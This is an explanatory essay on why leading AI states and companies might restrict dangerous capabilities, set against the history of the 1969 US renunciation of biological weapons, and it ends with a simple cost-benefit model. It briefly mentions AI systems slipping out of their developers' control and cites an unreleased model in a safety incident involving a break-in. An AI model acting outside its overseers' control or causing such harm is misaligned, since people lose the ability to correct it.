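# Why leading AI powers might favor capability restrictions, and whether that makes AI safer

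## Kinds of capability restriction and who can impose them

A capability restriction is any rule or act that limits who may build, hold or use a dangerous ability. Governments have long applied such limits to nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and in recent years they and AI companies have begun to apply them to AI. The leading AI powers, meaning the states and companies at or near the frontier of the technology, are best able to impose these limits. They also have a selfish reason to do so, because their lead shrinks as a capability spreads to actors that did not have it, a process that arms-control specialists call proliferation. A restriction imposed to protect a lead may not make anyone else safer.

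Capability restrictions differ in what the leader itself gives up. In a *renunciation*, an actor gives up the capability. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon ended its program, partly because weaker states could afford such weapons too. In a *denial*, the actor keeps the capability and stops others from getting it. In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce limited sales of advanced AI chips to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). American companies still buy the same chips.

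A *mutual limit* is a restriction that two or more holders of a capability accept together. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to restrict their own missile defenses. Some people at leading AI companies now want similar limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and OpenAI has since published his proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

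Cooperation between leading powers counts as a mutual limit only if they limit themselves. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, traces the 1968 nuclear nonproliferation treaty to a time when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. Their cooperation was mostly denial, because it restricted other countries more than the superpowers themselves.

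### Points of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to AI. Skilled people combine these into a trained model. Someone can realistically restrict access to four things in this process: the chips, the finished model's weights, a model that its developer hosts, and research know-how.

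Chips are the easiest to restrict because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. Training a large model is also hard to hide, since it takes thousands of specialized processors in a data center that uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues add that a small number of firms dominate several steps of chip production, including design and fabrication. Those firms control the supply directly, and the states with jurisdiction over them can use export controls, which are legal requirements to get a government license before sending goods, software or access abroad.

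A Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained. The November rule targets this practice. It requires data centers and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers, so data-center operators now help control access too. It also adds a license requirement for five countries outside the embargo list (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where Johnson says the Commerce Secretary saw an unusually high risk of diversion.

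Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The company that trained the model decides whether to publish them. If it does, the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, explains that after release the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard for everyone or withdraw the model. But open weights let a hospital or a small firm run a model privately and cheaply, and they make some kinds of safety research possible, so restricting their release has real drawbacks. A company that keeps its weights private must still guard them against theft.

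Most frontier models reach the public only as hosted services. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. The developer can therefore restrict how a model is used, as well as decide whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a release with stronger safeguards, though a more cautious company might have withheld the model. Hosting does not fully protect a model's capabilities, because a paying customer can copy some of them through distillation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines this as training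 a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

Nobody fully controls research know-how. Companies keep their training methods secret, but their employees know them, and employees talk and change jobs. Sastry and colleagues class algorithms, data and trained models as goods that people can easily share and can use without depleting. In one of the works that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and concludes that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak at a similar rate. He is inferring this from one case, but that project had guarded sites and censored mail, and a commercial laboratory would struggle to match either.

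### Who leads, and what each leader wants

In December 2026, US companies lead at the frontier. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, ahead of all other publicly available models on December 3. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. The gap varies by field. When British and American government institutes tested an earlier Kimi model, it trailed the US leaders by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. These comparisons cover only public models. Sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies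 have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, had earlier called such systems both America's greatest technological advantage and an overlooked vulnerability. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so the true gap between the countries is uncertain.

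"The leader" can therefore mean the United States or a company such as Anthropic, and their interests differ. A state wants an advantage over other states and protection from attackers at home and abroad. A company wants revenue and an advantage over its competitors, including domestic ones. The difference is clearest with chips, because a chipmaker loses income on every sale the government blocks. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. Governments and companies can also disagree about open weights. A company that trails the frontier gives up little by releasing its model's weights and may win users by doing so, while its government might prefer to keep the same capability scarce.

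At other times a company has more reason than its government to hold back. Mills reports that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep new frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. The companies would lose sales, but they could still use the models in their own research while denying competitors that help. Employees told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Both companies say they do restrain themselves. OpenAI points to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model while it improved security.

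A company can restrict only its own products, and a competitor may offer the same capability a few months later. A state can bind every company under its jurisdiction, but it can restrict foreign developers only by controlling access to something they need from it, at present mainly chips.

### Three harms that a restriction might reduce

Whether a restriction makes people safer also depends on the dangers they face. The most familiar danger is misuse by others, such as a criminal group or hostile government using a capable model to break into a power company's network or design a pathogen. Denial is meant to prevent this, and it can protect people far beyond the leader's borders if the same attackers might target them.

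A second harm comes from the leader's own systems, which can malfunction or get out of its control. In the extreme case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a loss of control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Denial doesn't directly address this harm, because the leader keeps building and running its own systems. Keeping a model in-house doesn't either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and she notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

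The leader could also abuse its power. A government with sole command of the strongest AI could use it to coerce other countries or to watch and silence its own citizens, and a company in that position could dictate terms to its customers and perhaps to its government. Successfully denying rivals the technology can make this worse, since it removes those who might have resisted. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favor controls on computing power, list concentration of power among the risks of those controls.

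A restriction can therefore reduce one harm and increase another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a world like today's, where governments leave AI companies largely alone, with a "US National Project" in which the American government races ahead and takes unilateral control of AI worldwide, an extreme form of denial. It rates the project as lowering the risk of misuse from high to low, leaving the risk of loss of control high, and raising the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime from medium to high. Only an internationally coordinated halt, the scenario closest to a mutual limit, scores low on loss of control. These ratings are the judgments of two authors who openly favor a halt and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants one for frontier AI development. A reader who expects the leader to solve the control problem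 would rate the scenarios differently. But misuse and loss of control are different risks, so showing that a restriction reduces one does little to establish its effect on the other.

### Five questions to ask of a restriction

The motive behind a restriction is often hard to establish, and leaders rarely have only one. Its terms and effects are easier to examine.

1. Does the restriction bind whoever imposes it? Renunciations and mutual limits do by definition. Many company policies do so in part: a developer may bar the public from a model and still use it freely in its own research, which leaves the risk of an accident where it was.

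2. Does it slow the spread, and for how long? The right comparison is with what would have happened without the restriction, and that is seldom easy to know. The useful quantity is the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools. A delay that nobody uses is worth much less.

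3. Can outsiders check it? Chips do well here, and Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry and compulsory reports on large training runs. A company's use of its own unreleased models does badly. Much of what the public knows about the current ones comes from anonymous employees talking to reporters.

4. What do those shut out receive? In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent, on the reading by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarizes. She also describes a "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which participating states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and withhold key inputs from states that stay out. A country that gets nothing in return has every reason to smuggle, rent or build its own supply.

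5. Does it survive a change in the leader's interest? The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when it wanted missile defenses more than it wanted the limit. Many AI restrictions would be easier to drop than a treaty. Commerce issued its November chip rule without the usual advance notice and public comment, and a company can rewrite its release policy in an afternoon.

Observers who agree on these questions still expect very different answers. Some hold that the leader's wish to stay ahead produces real restraint, because a dangerous capability threatens fewer people when few actors have it. Others reply that the leader is also racing its rivals and making money from the capability, and that these pressures will usually outweigh the reasons for restraint. Critics of concentrated power agree that leaders impose restrictions, but see them as entrenchment, meaning that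 leaders use them to make their own position harder to challenge. A fourth group expects that attempts to deny others a capability will fail whatever the motive, and would rather work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from a capability that has already spread.

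## Why the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969

In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, which spread disease with living organisms such as the anthrax bacterium. There was a good argument from self-interest for doing so, but the records of 1969 show that officials decided mostly on other grounds. The argument was that germ weapons are cheap, so if they worked well, they would do more to help weak countries threaten the United States than to help the United States threaten them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a friend of President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made this argument.

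### The program and the review

The program was about 25 years old and small by military standards. Army scientists developed germ weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas could start mass production within 30 days. The arsenal held lethal agents, two meant to sicken people without killing them, and others for destroying crops. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year and measured the stockpiles in pounds, according to minutes reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). He was presumably leaving out the anti-crop agents. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior foreign-policy and defense officials, noted that the Army had been replacing 16 tons of one such agent, wheat rust, each year.

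Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird started the review. On April 30, 1969, he asked Kissinger for an immediate study of chemical and biological warfare because he expected criticism of the programs to grow, according to Wampler (2001) in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, an annotated collection of declassified documents. Meselson testified in the Senate the same day, according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). The shared date may be a coincidence, but Congress was plainly losing patience. By early July the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed halting development of new chemical and biological weapons, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme*.

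Kissinger ordered the study on May 28 in National Security Study Memorandum 59. He asked the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the science adviser and the arms control agency to assess the foreign threat and how useful the weapons were. They also had to consider whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Pentagon was slow with its share, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October 5, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

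Scientists reached a view sooner. That summer the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. In July the Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a one-day meeting of 29 specialists. Meselson co-chaired it, and Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff took part. The Salk Institute's president told Kissinger that the group thought germ weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent (Slater, 1969). He also passed on a proposal for a unilateral American ban, made by James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

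The scientists' doubts were about timing and control. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, estimated that a germ attack might take two weeks to become apparent and that retaliation would take two more. Nobody could be sure how far a disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. The NSC staff agreed that commanders could not predict or confine the effects, and added that germ weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Lethal agents therefore had "no clearly defined military utility." Incapacitating agents looked useful mainly for a surprise attack on an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate.

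The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. They argued that an American arsenal helped deter others from using germs, that it cost very little as insurance against a surprise, and that rebuilding it would take two or three years if the government closed Pine Bluff. They also argued that incapacitating agents might help in an amphibious landing, and that having no means of response would be a catastrophe, since nobody could verify what an enemy had.

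Before a meeting of senior officials on October 30, Kissinger's staff drafted remarks for him that described deterrence and retaliation with biological weapons as "doubtful at best," according to the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. In a memo of November 17, Kissinger gave Nixon four options, ranging from a full arsenal to defensive research only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and so did Kissinger, with just enough offensive work to guard against technological surprise.

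The NSC met the next afternoon for less than two hours. Nixon began by calling the matter "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge." Wheeler presented the Chiefs' case, but later conceded that they felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and wanted a minimal research program for defense. Laird, who was responsible for the program, said that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them. According to the minutes, nobody except Wheeler defended them.

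On November 25, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defensive work such as immunization. His public reason, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), was that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed scientists to study offensive uses of germs as far as necessary to design defenses.

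### Meselson's cheap-weapon argument

Meselson, interviewed at 94 for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, traced his interest to a visit to Fort Detrick in 1963, when he was a summer consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A colonel showed him a seven-story building with fake windows and said the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought that was the best possible reason to stop. He wanted strategic weapons, which can destroy an enemy's cities and not just its troops, to stay so expensive that only the United States could afford them, and he compared a working germ weapon to a hydrogen bomb that anybody could buy for a dollar.

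The argument for giving up biological weapons was that the United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons, so an anthrax arsenal would add almost nothing to its power. For a poor country without that alternative, a cheap germ weapon would be an equalizer, a capability that lets a weak actor threaten a strong one. People had long called chemical weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb," and the phrase fits germ weapons better because a small quantity can reach a whole city. American research would also do the difficult early work for everyone else, so the program would harm the United States more as it succeeded.

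This reasoning is compatible with the finding of low military value. The NSC staff thought germ weapons were of little use to a country with a nuclear arsenal, whereas Meselson feared that they might be of great use to a country without one.

His argument also explains why the United States would renounce biological weapons instead of trying to deny them to others. The NSC staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce biological agents, so there was no difficult step to control, as there was with uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons. The United States could only decline to develop the weapons and make them less respectable to own.

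It is much harder to show that the argument influenced anyone in 1969. As Wampler points out, neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so the case must rest on documents from the time. The NSC staff noted that germ weapons were inexpensive and easy to produce, but drew no conclusion about weaker states. None of the arguments for or against germ weapons in the interagency options paper of November 10, Kissinger's memo or the minutes of November 18 concerns their spread. Nixon did not mention it in his statement either. Officials certainly knew of the danger. Mauroni's collection includes a Johnson-era intelligence estimate on the proliferation of chemical and biological weapons, and the options paper included a warning that using tear gas in combat could encourage the spread of chemical weapons.

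Meselson may well have made his case to Kissinger in conversation. The two had met over lunch at Harvard, and after Nixon's election they ran into each other at the Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing." But the one paper Guhin later singled out from the months of the review was about the Geneva Protocol. On the evening of the announcement, Meselson phoned Kissinger and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to notes of the call, held in the same archive as Slater's letter, Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He was praising the paper's political value, and nothing in his answer suggests that the cheap-weapon argument had changed his mind.

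Meselson did make the argument in writing two months later, while the government was deciding its policy on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970), he pointed out that America's "great wealth" let it use conventional munitions in enormous quantities that few countries could match. He argued that toxin weapons might cover large areas cheaply, so poorer countries and forces would want them, "to our disadvantage." He advised against pioneering the technology. The paper shows that he did not invent the argument in old age, and Guhin's outline of the paper for Kissinger included the point about proliferation. But Nixon had already decided to give up biological weapons, so the paper is not evidence of his reasons.

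### Other explanations

The documents give the strongest support to low military value as an explanation, and Meselson's recollections also support it. He said that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in a biological weapon. An air force can't work out how many planes to send on an attack without knowing how much of an agent makes a person ill. Researchers did know this for tularemia, or rabbit fever, because Seventh-day Adventist soldiers who objected to killing had volunteered to be infected and treated. Even so, as far as Meselson knew, the Air Force did not buy the weapon.

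The weapons may have worked better than their critics allowed. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, says Nixon ended the program just when it "had finally reached fruition." A footnote in the options paper also said tests had shown that the agents could be controlled in some uses short of a strategic attack. But technical success did not guarantee military demand, and by November even the Joint Chiefs were not fighting hard for the weapons.

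But a government can keep a mediocre weapon for decades if it costs only $7 million a year. Nixon could give up germ weapons without losing much because they had little value, but he must have had another reason for doing it.

Public anger was much of the reason. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a test of nerve agent, and opposition to the Vietnam War made every unusual weapon look worse. Wampler writes that the administration felt an urgent need to answer its critics. DuBridge wanted heavy publicity for a renunciation, to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity." Laird told Kissinger the day before the NSC meeting that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. Nixon called the public relations side very important, and the day after the announcement he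 had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

The Vietnam War gave Nixon a further reason to offer a concession, and giving up biological weapons let him appear generous without taking anything away from troops in the field. American forces were using large amounts of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and many governments thought the Geneva Protocol prohibited this use of tear gas. Nixon did not intend to stop. He agreed to send the Protocol to the Senate, but the decision memorandum exempted both tear gas and herbicides.

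Laird also wanted to protect the chemical arsenal. In the summer of 1969 he told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped two separate programs together. At the NSC meeting he complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, although he considered chemical weapons necessary for deterrence. The first item of Nixon's order abolished the term. If the aim was to draw criticism away from chemical weapons, the change did not work for long. Mauroni thinks that Congress never accepted the distinction and that plans to modernize the chemical arsenal suffered as a result.

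Diplomatic considerations also favored giving up biological weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty against them in July 1969, and Kissinger advised Nixon that the United States could support it only if its own program was purely defensive. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the meeting that UN delegates were generally concerned about chemical and biological weapons and that a cooperative position would avoid immediate trouble. But a wish for good relations would hardly have been enough on its own, since Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson saw no significant foreign pressure to scrap chemical stockpiles, and Nixon kept them.

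Criticism led the government to review its weapons, the review found that biological weapons were of little use, and renouncing them brought political rewards at home and abroad. The fear that others would acquire these cheap weapons may have strengthened the case for a few people, above all Meselson, but the records do not show that Nixon needed that argument to make his decision.

### Chemical weapons and toxins

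Two related decisions help to separate these motives. Nixon's order kept the offensive chemical program, although Wampler says that he ended it along with the biological one. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate in kind if deterrence failed. The National Security Council staff counted about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents in the American inventory.

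Officials valued chemical weapons as a way to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. Soldiers under chemical attack have to wear masks and heavy protective clothing, which slows them down. If only one side can use nerve agents, only the other side's army has to fight that way. An American arsenal would impose the same burden on Soviet troops in Europe, which would remove much of the Soviet Union's reason to use chemical weapons first. Biological weapons offered no comparable advantage because they act slowly and a mask is enough to stop most of them.

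Chemical weapons could spread as well. The specialists at the July meeting had warned Kissinger that they were "as readily produced as most ordinary ordnance" and that future enemies would probably use them against American troops. If fear of cheap weapons had been driving policy, Nixon should have hesitated to keep chemical weapons. Meselson's supporters can fairly reply that his argument was about cheap strategic weapons, and that chemical weapons suit a battlefield better than a city because attacks take large quantities of agent. Still, military value alone would predict both decisions, since the government gave up biological weapons, which its officials thought useless, and kept chemical weapons, which they thought useful.

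Nixon had not mentioned toxins in November, and the decision on them came next. Toxins are poisons such as ricin, from the castor bean, and botulinum toxin, from a bacterium. Because they come from living things but cannot reproduce or cause an epidemic, officials could reasonably class them with either chemicals or germs. The Army owned some 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another toxin that incapacitates people. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth developing further.

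According to Meselson, the Chiefs wanted to classify toxins as chemical weapons and keep them, while the State Department wanted to give them up entirely. Kissinger favored a compromise that would ban toxins taken from living organisms but allow identical synthetic ones. Meselson objected that many people would see any toxin program as a retreat from the November promise. He quoted a *Washington Post* editorial that said Nixon could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

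In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins, however made. Meselson's 1970 paper had put the argument about spread before Kissinger's staff in time for the decision, but Meselson recalled Kissinger telling him later that only the section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon. This remark is secondhand, and Meselson was repeating it half a century later. He also got details wrong in the interview, quoting an editorial as saying that Nixon had renounced "nerve gas," which Nixon never did. But the paper does contain a section on presidential credibility, and Guhin's outline for Kissinger repeated it.

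### The Convention and the Soviet program

The unilateral American decision to renounce biological weapons made a treaty possible. In 1972 the United States joined more than 100 countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits its members from possessing biological or toxin weapons but allows defensive research. The treaty made the limit mutual, at least on paper.

The Convention has no inspection system. The British draft had already left out on-site checks and relied on investigating complaints through the United Nations. Governments later spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001 because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and business secrets. Meselson, who had served on a US delegation to the talks, blamed the drug industry's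 trade association for assuming that companies would object to visits. The head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, told him he would welcome them, but the United States had already pulled out by then.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. It built the largest biological weapons program in history behind a civilian front. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the program had existed.

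The Soviet government may have reasoned in part that the American renunciation was a hoax. Wampler lists several reasons for this suspicion. A former head of the US program had said in 1964 that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The American defensive program left room for some offensive research. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had disobeyed Nixon's order and kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. The Soviet government was already expanding its program in the early 1970s, so that revelation can't explain the program, but it must have made American assurances harder to believe. Without inspections, neither country could easily have shown the other that it was telling the truth.

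### Whether the renunciation slowed the spread

Nixon's decision clearly did not restrain the Soviet Union. Its effect on weaker countries, the ones that Meselson worried about, is much less certain. Iraq and South Africa both began secret programs in the 1980s. Few other governments are known to have built serious arsenals, but that is weak evidence that the decision discouraged them, because few had seemed interested beforehand. The National Security Council staff knew of no country in 1969 that considered biological weapons important to its security, and Wheeler told Nixon that the American program was the only one in the "free world."

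The United States kept its chemical weapons, which allows a rough comparison. Over the next two decades Iraq, Syria and Libya built chemical arsenals, and Iraq used its weapons on a large scale against Iran. More countries acquired chemical weapons than biological ones, as one would expect if American restraint had helped limit the spread of biological weapons. But chemical weapons are more useful on a battlefield, so they might have spread further whatever Nixon had done.

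The records of governments that considered a germ weapons program and decided against it would be better evidence. If their officials cited the American decision or the Convention that followed, the case that the decision influenced other countries would be fairly strong. If they complained that the weapons were slow and unreliable, the same doubts that persuaded American officials would explain their restraint too. It would also help to know whether countries that did start programs used American research from before 1969, since ending new work could not erase what researchers at Fort Detrick had already learned.

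Statecraft asked Meselson whether more countries would have these weapons without the Convention, and he called it a very difficult question. He thought the main obstacle was deciding to have a program, because simple biological weapons take little money or skill after that. He thought even an unverified treaty could affect that decision, an idea he credited to a former Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to discuss a secret program, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. The Soviet case shows that a government can go ahead despite that objection.

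Meselson also worried that hearing how frightening germ weapons were might interest a leader who had never thought of them, so he wrote mostly for private circulation. When Nixon announced his decision, he told the whole world about the weapons, but he also made clear that the country with the most money to spend on them did not want them, which may have discouraged generals elsewhere.

### Why restraint was cheap

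The United States lost very little by giving up biological weapons in 1969. Its nuclear arsenal already deterred a biological attack, so ending the program left no obvious gap in its defenses. The program was small, the secretary of defense wanted to end it, and the Joint Chiefs cared more about chemical weapons. No private industry depended on selling biological weapons to other customers, so members of Congress had no such market to defend.

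Nixon also kept ways to reverse the decision. His order allowed research for defense, including some study of offensive methods. According to Kissinger's October talking points, the country could quickly return to making agents for offensive use with a research base and the Pine Bluff plant in readiness. That option shrank once the government destroyed its stocks and turned the production site over to civilian research, but officials could still see the choice as reversible when Nixon made it.

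Officials in 1969 had discussed a foreign threat, but defensive research also created a risk at home, because it kept dangerous material and skilled people in place. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist in the Army's biological defense program.

Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had planned to tell the NSC that American knowledge of Soviet biological and chemical weapons was "very limited." This ignorance mattered less than it would have in most arms agreements, where it would have been a strong reason to demand inspections or keep a matching arsenal, because American plans did not depend on retaliating with biological weapons. Wheeler himself told Nixon that if an enemy used biological weapons, the United States would have to respond with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons.

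## The view that leading powers gain by keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons, which were worth little to him. Advanced AI is worth a great deal to the states and companies that lead in it, so few people expect them to give it up. But several writers expect leading states to keep its most dangerous uses scarce. They argue, much as Meselson did, that the strongest country has the most to lose when a cheap weapon lets weak ones threaten it. If they are right, restrictions on AI need not depend on goodwill, because a government will enforce them for as long as it benefits from them.

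### Cheap weapons and the strongest state

Some weapons are expensive because of their materials and others because of the skill needed to make them. A government that wants a nuclear bomb has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which requires an industrial plant even with good advice. A biological weapon takes a modest laboratory and a lot of expertise. Choussat argues in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that AI will supply the expertise, and so will lower the cost of biological, chemical and computer weapons much more than that of nuclear ones.

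Choussat's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but when it tried to make an anthrax weapon it grew a harmless vaccine strain, and its nerve agent was too impure to kill on the scale it wanted. Choussat concludes that competent technical help would have made its weapons far deadlier. That is plausible, but it rests on one group, and some of what the cult lacked may have been hands-on laboratory practice, which is harder to get from a chatbot than facts.

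A weak government could use the same help. Choussat suggests that a regime unable to get nuclear weapons might turn to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Most immune systems might fail to recognize them. Such a weapon would be useless for conquest because it could kill everyone, including its owner's people, but it might work very well as a threat to deter invasion.

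North Korea is poor and its conventional forces are no match for America's, but its small nuclear arsenal deters the United States from attacking it. As the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote, "We can bomb Iran, but we can't North Korea" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). If AI let dozens of governments and private groups pose comparable threats, the United States would lose more freedom of action than any other country, because it has the most now.

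The equalizer argument is strongest for weapons that work in small quantities, and weaker where the side with more computers wins. An engineered virus does the same damage whoever makes it, so a small group with a capable model could threaten a superpower. Hacking depends more on volume. A state with a million processors can run far more AI agents than a gang with ten, and can use them to repair its own software as well as attack other people's.

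### The state's monopoly on force

Governments also have a domestic reason to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. A state that can't overpower the armed groups on its own territory can't enforce its laws, which is why political theorists since Max Weber have defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Smith, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Smith points out that Americans may own guns, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. He thinks no government will leave AI in private hands if it becomes as powerful as its makers predict.

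Smith was writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over whether the company could limit how the military used its models. He quoted Thompson's argument that the United States would have every incentive to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the armed forces. Thompson did not think current models were anywhere near that powerful, but he argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons himself and should expect the government to take the comparison seriously.

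This motive puts a leading state in conflict with a leading company as well as with terrorists. But a government can satisfy it just by getting the company to obey, which leaves the capability as strong and as common as before. Smith also gives a reason for governments to hold back. The public may own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd with one, because strict control would wreck the economy. He suspected that governments had not regulated AI agents as weapons mainly because nobody had yet used one in an attack horrible enough to change their minds.

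### When it pays to renounce and when it pays to deny

A small model helps to separate the cases in which a leader should give up a capability from those in which it should guard one. Suppose a capability is worth *v* to the leader, and *n* other actors might acquire it. If the leader keeps it, each of them becomes more likely to get it, because they can copy the research, steal the results or decide that they need to catch up. Call that increase in probability *q*, and let each acquisition cost the leader *L*. The expected loss from spread is then *n* × *q* × *L*, and the leader does better to renounce the capability when

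*v* < *n* × *q* × *L*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a weapon is worth 10 units to a country with a nuclear arsenal. Twenty other states and groups might want it. If the country keeps the weapon, each one's chance of getting it rises by 5 percentage points, and each acquisition would do the country 100 units of harm. On average, one extra actor acquires the weapon (20 × 0.05), so the expected loss is 100 units and the country should renounce it. Renouncing would still be right if the true increase were much smaller than 5 points, because the expected loss equals the weapon's value only when the increase falls to half a percentage point.

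A general-purpose technology might be worth 10,000 because it raises output across the economy and strengthens the armed forces. If each acquisition by another actor does 1,000 in harm, ten times as much as before, and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss is 1,000, only a tenth of the technology's value. Giving up the technology would be worthwhile only if keeping it raised every other actor's chance of acquiring it by more than 50 percentage points.

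The leader can also keep the capability and spend an amount *c* on stopping others, which cuts the added probability from *q* to some smaller number *r*. Denial beats keeping the capability unguarded when

*c* < *n* × (*q* − *r*) × *L*

If enforcement reduces the added chance from 5 percentage points to 2, it saves the owner of the general-purpose technology 600 (20 × 0.03 × 1,000), well above its cost of 200. The table compares the leader's gains under each policy, with renunciation set at zero and enforcement assumed to cost only 5 for the weapon.

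| Policy | Low-value weapon | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce | 0 | 0 |
| Keep, without enforcement | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 |
| Keep, and deny it to others | 10 − 40 − 5 = −35 | 10,000 − 400 − 200 = 9,400 |

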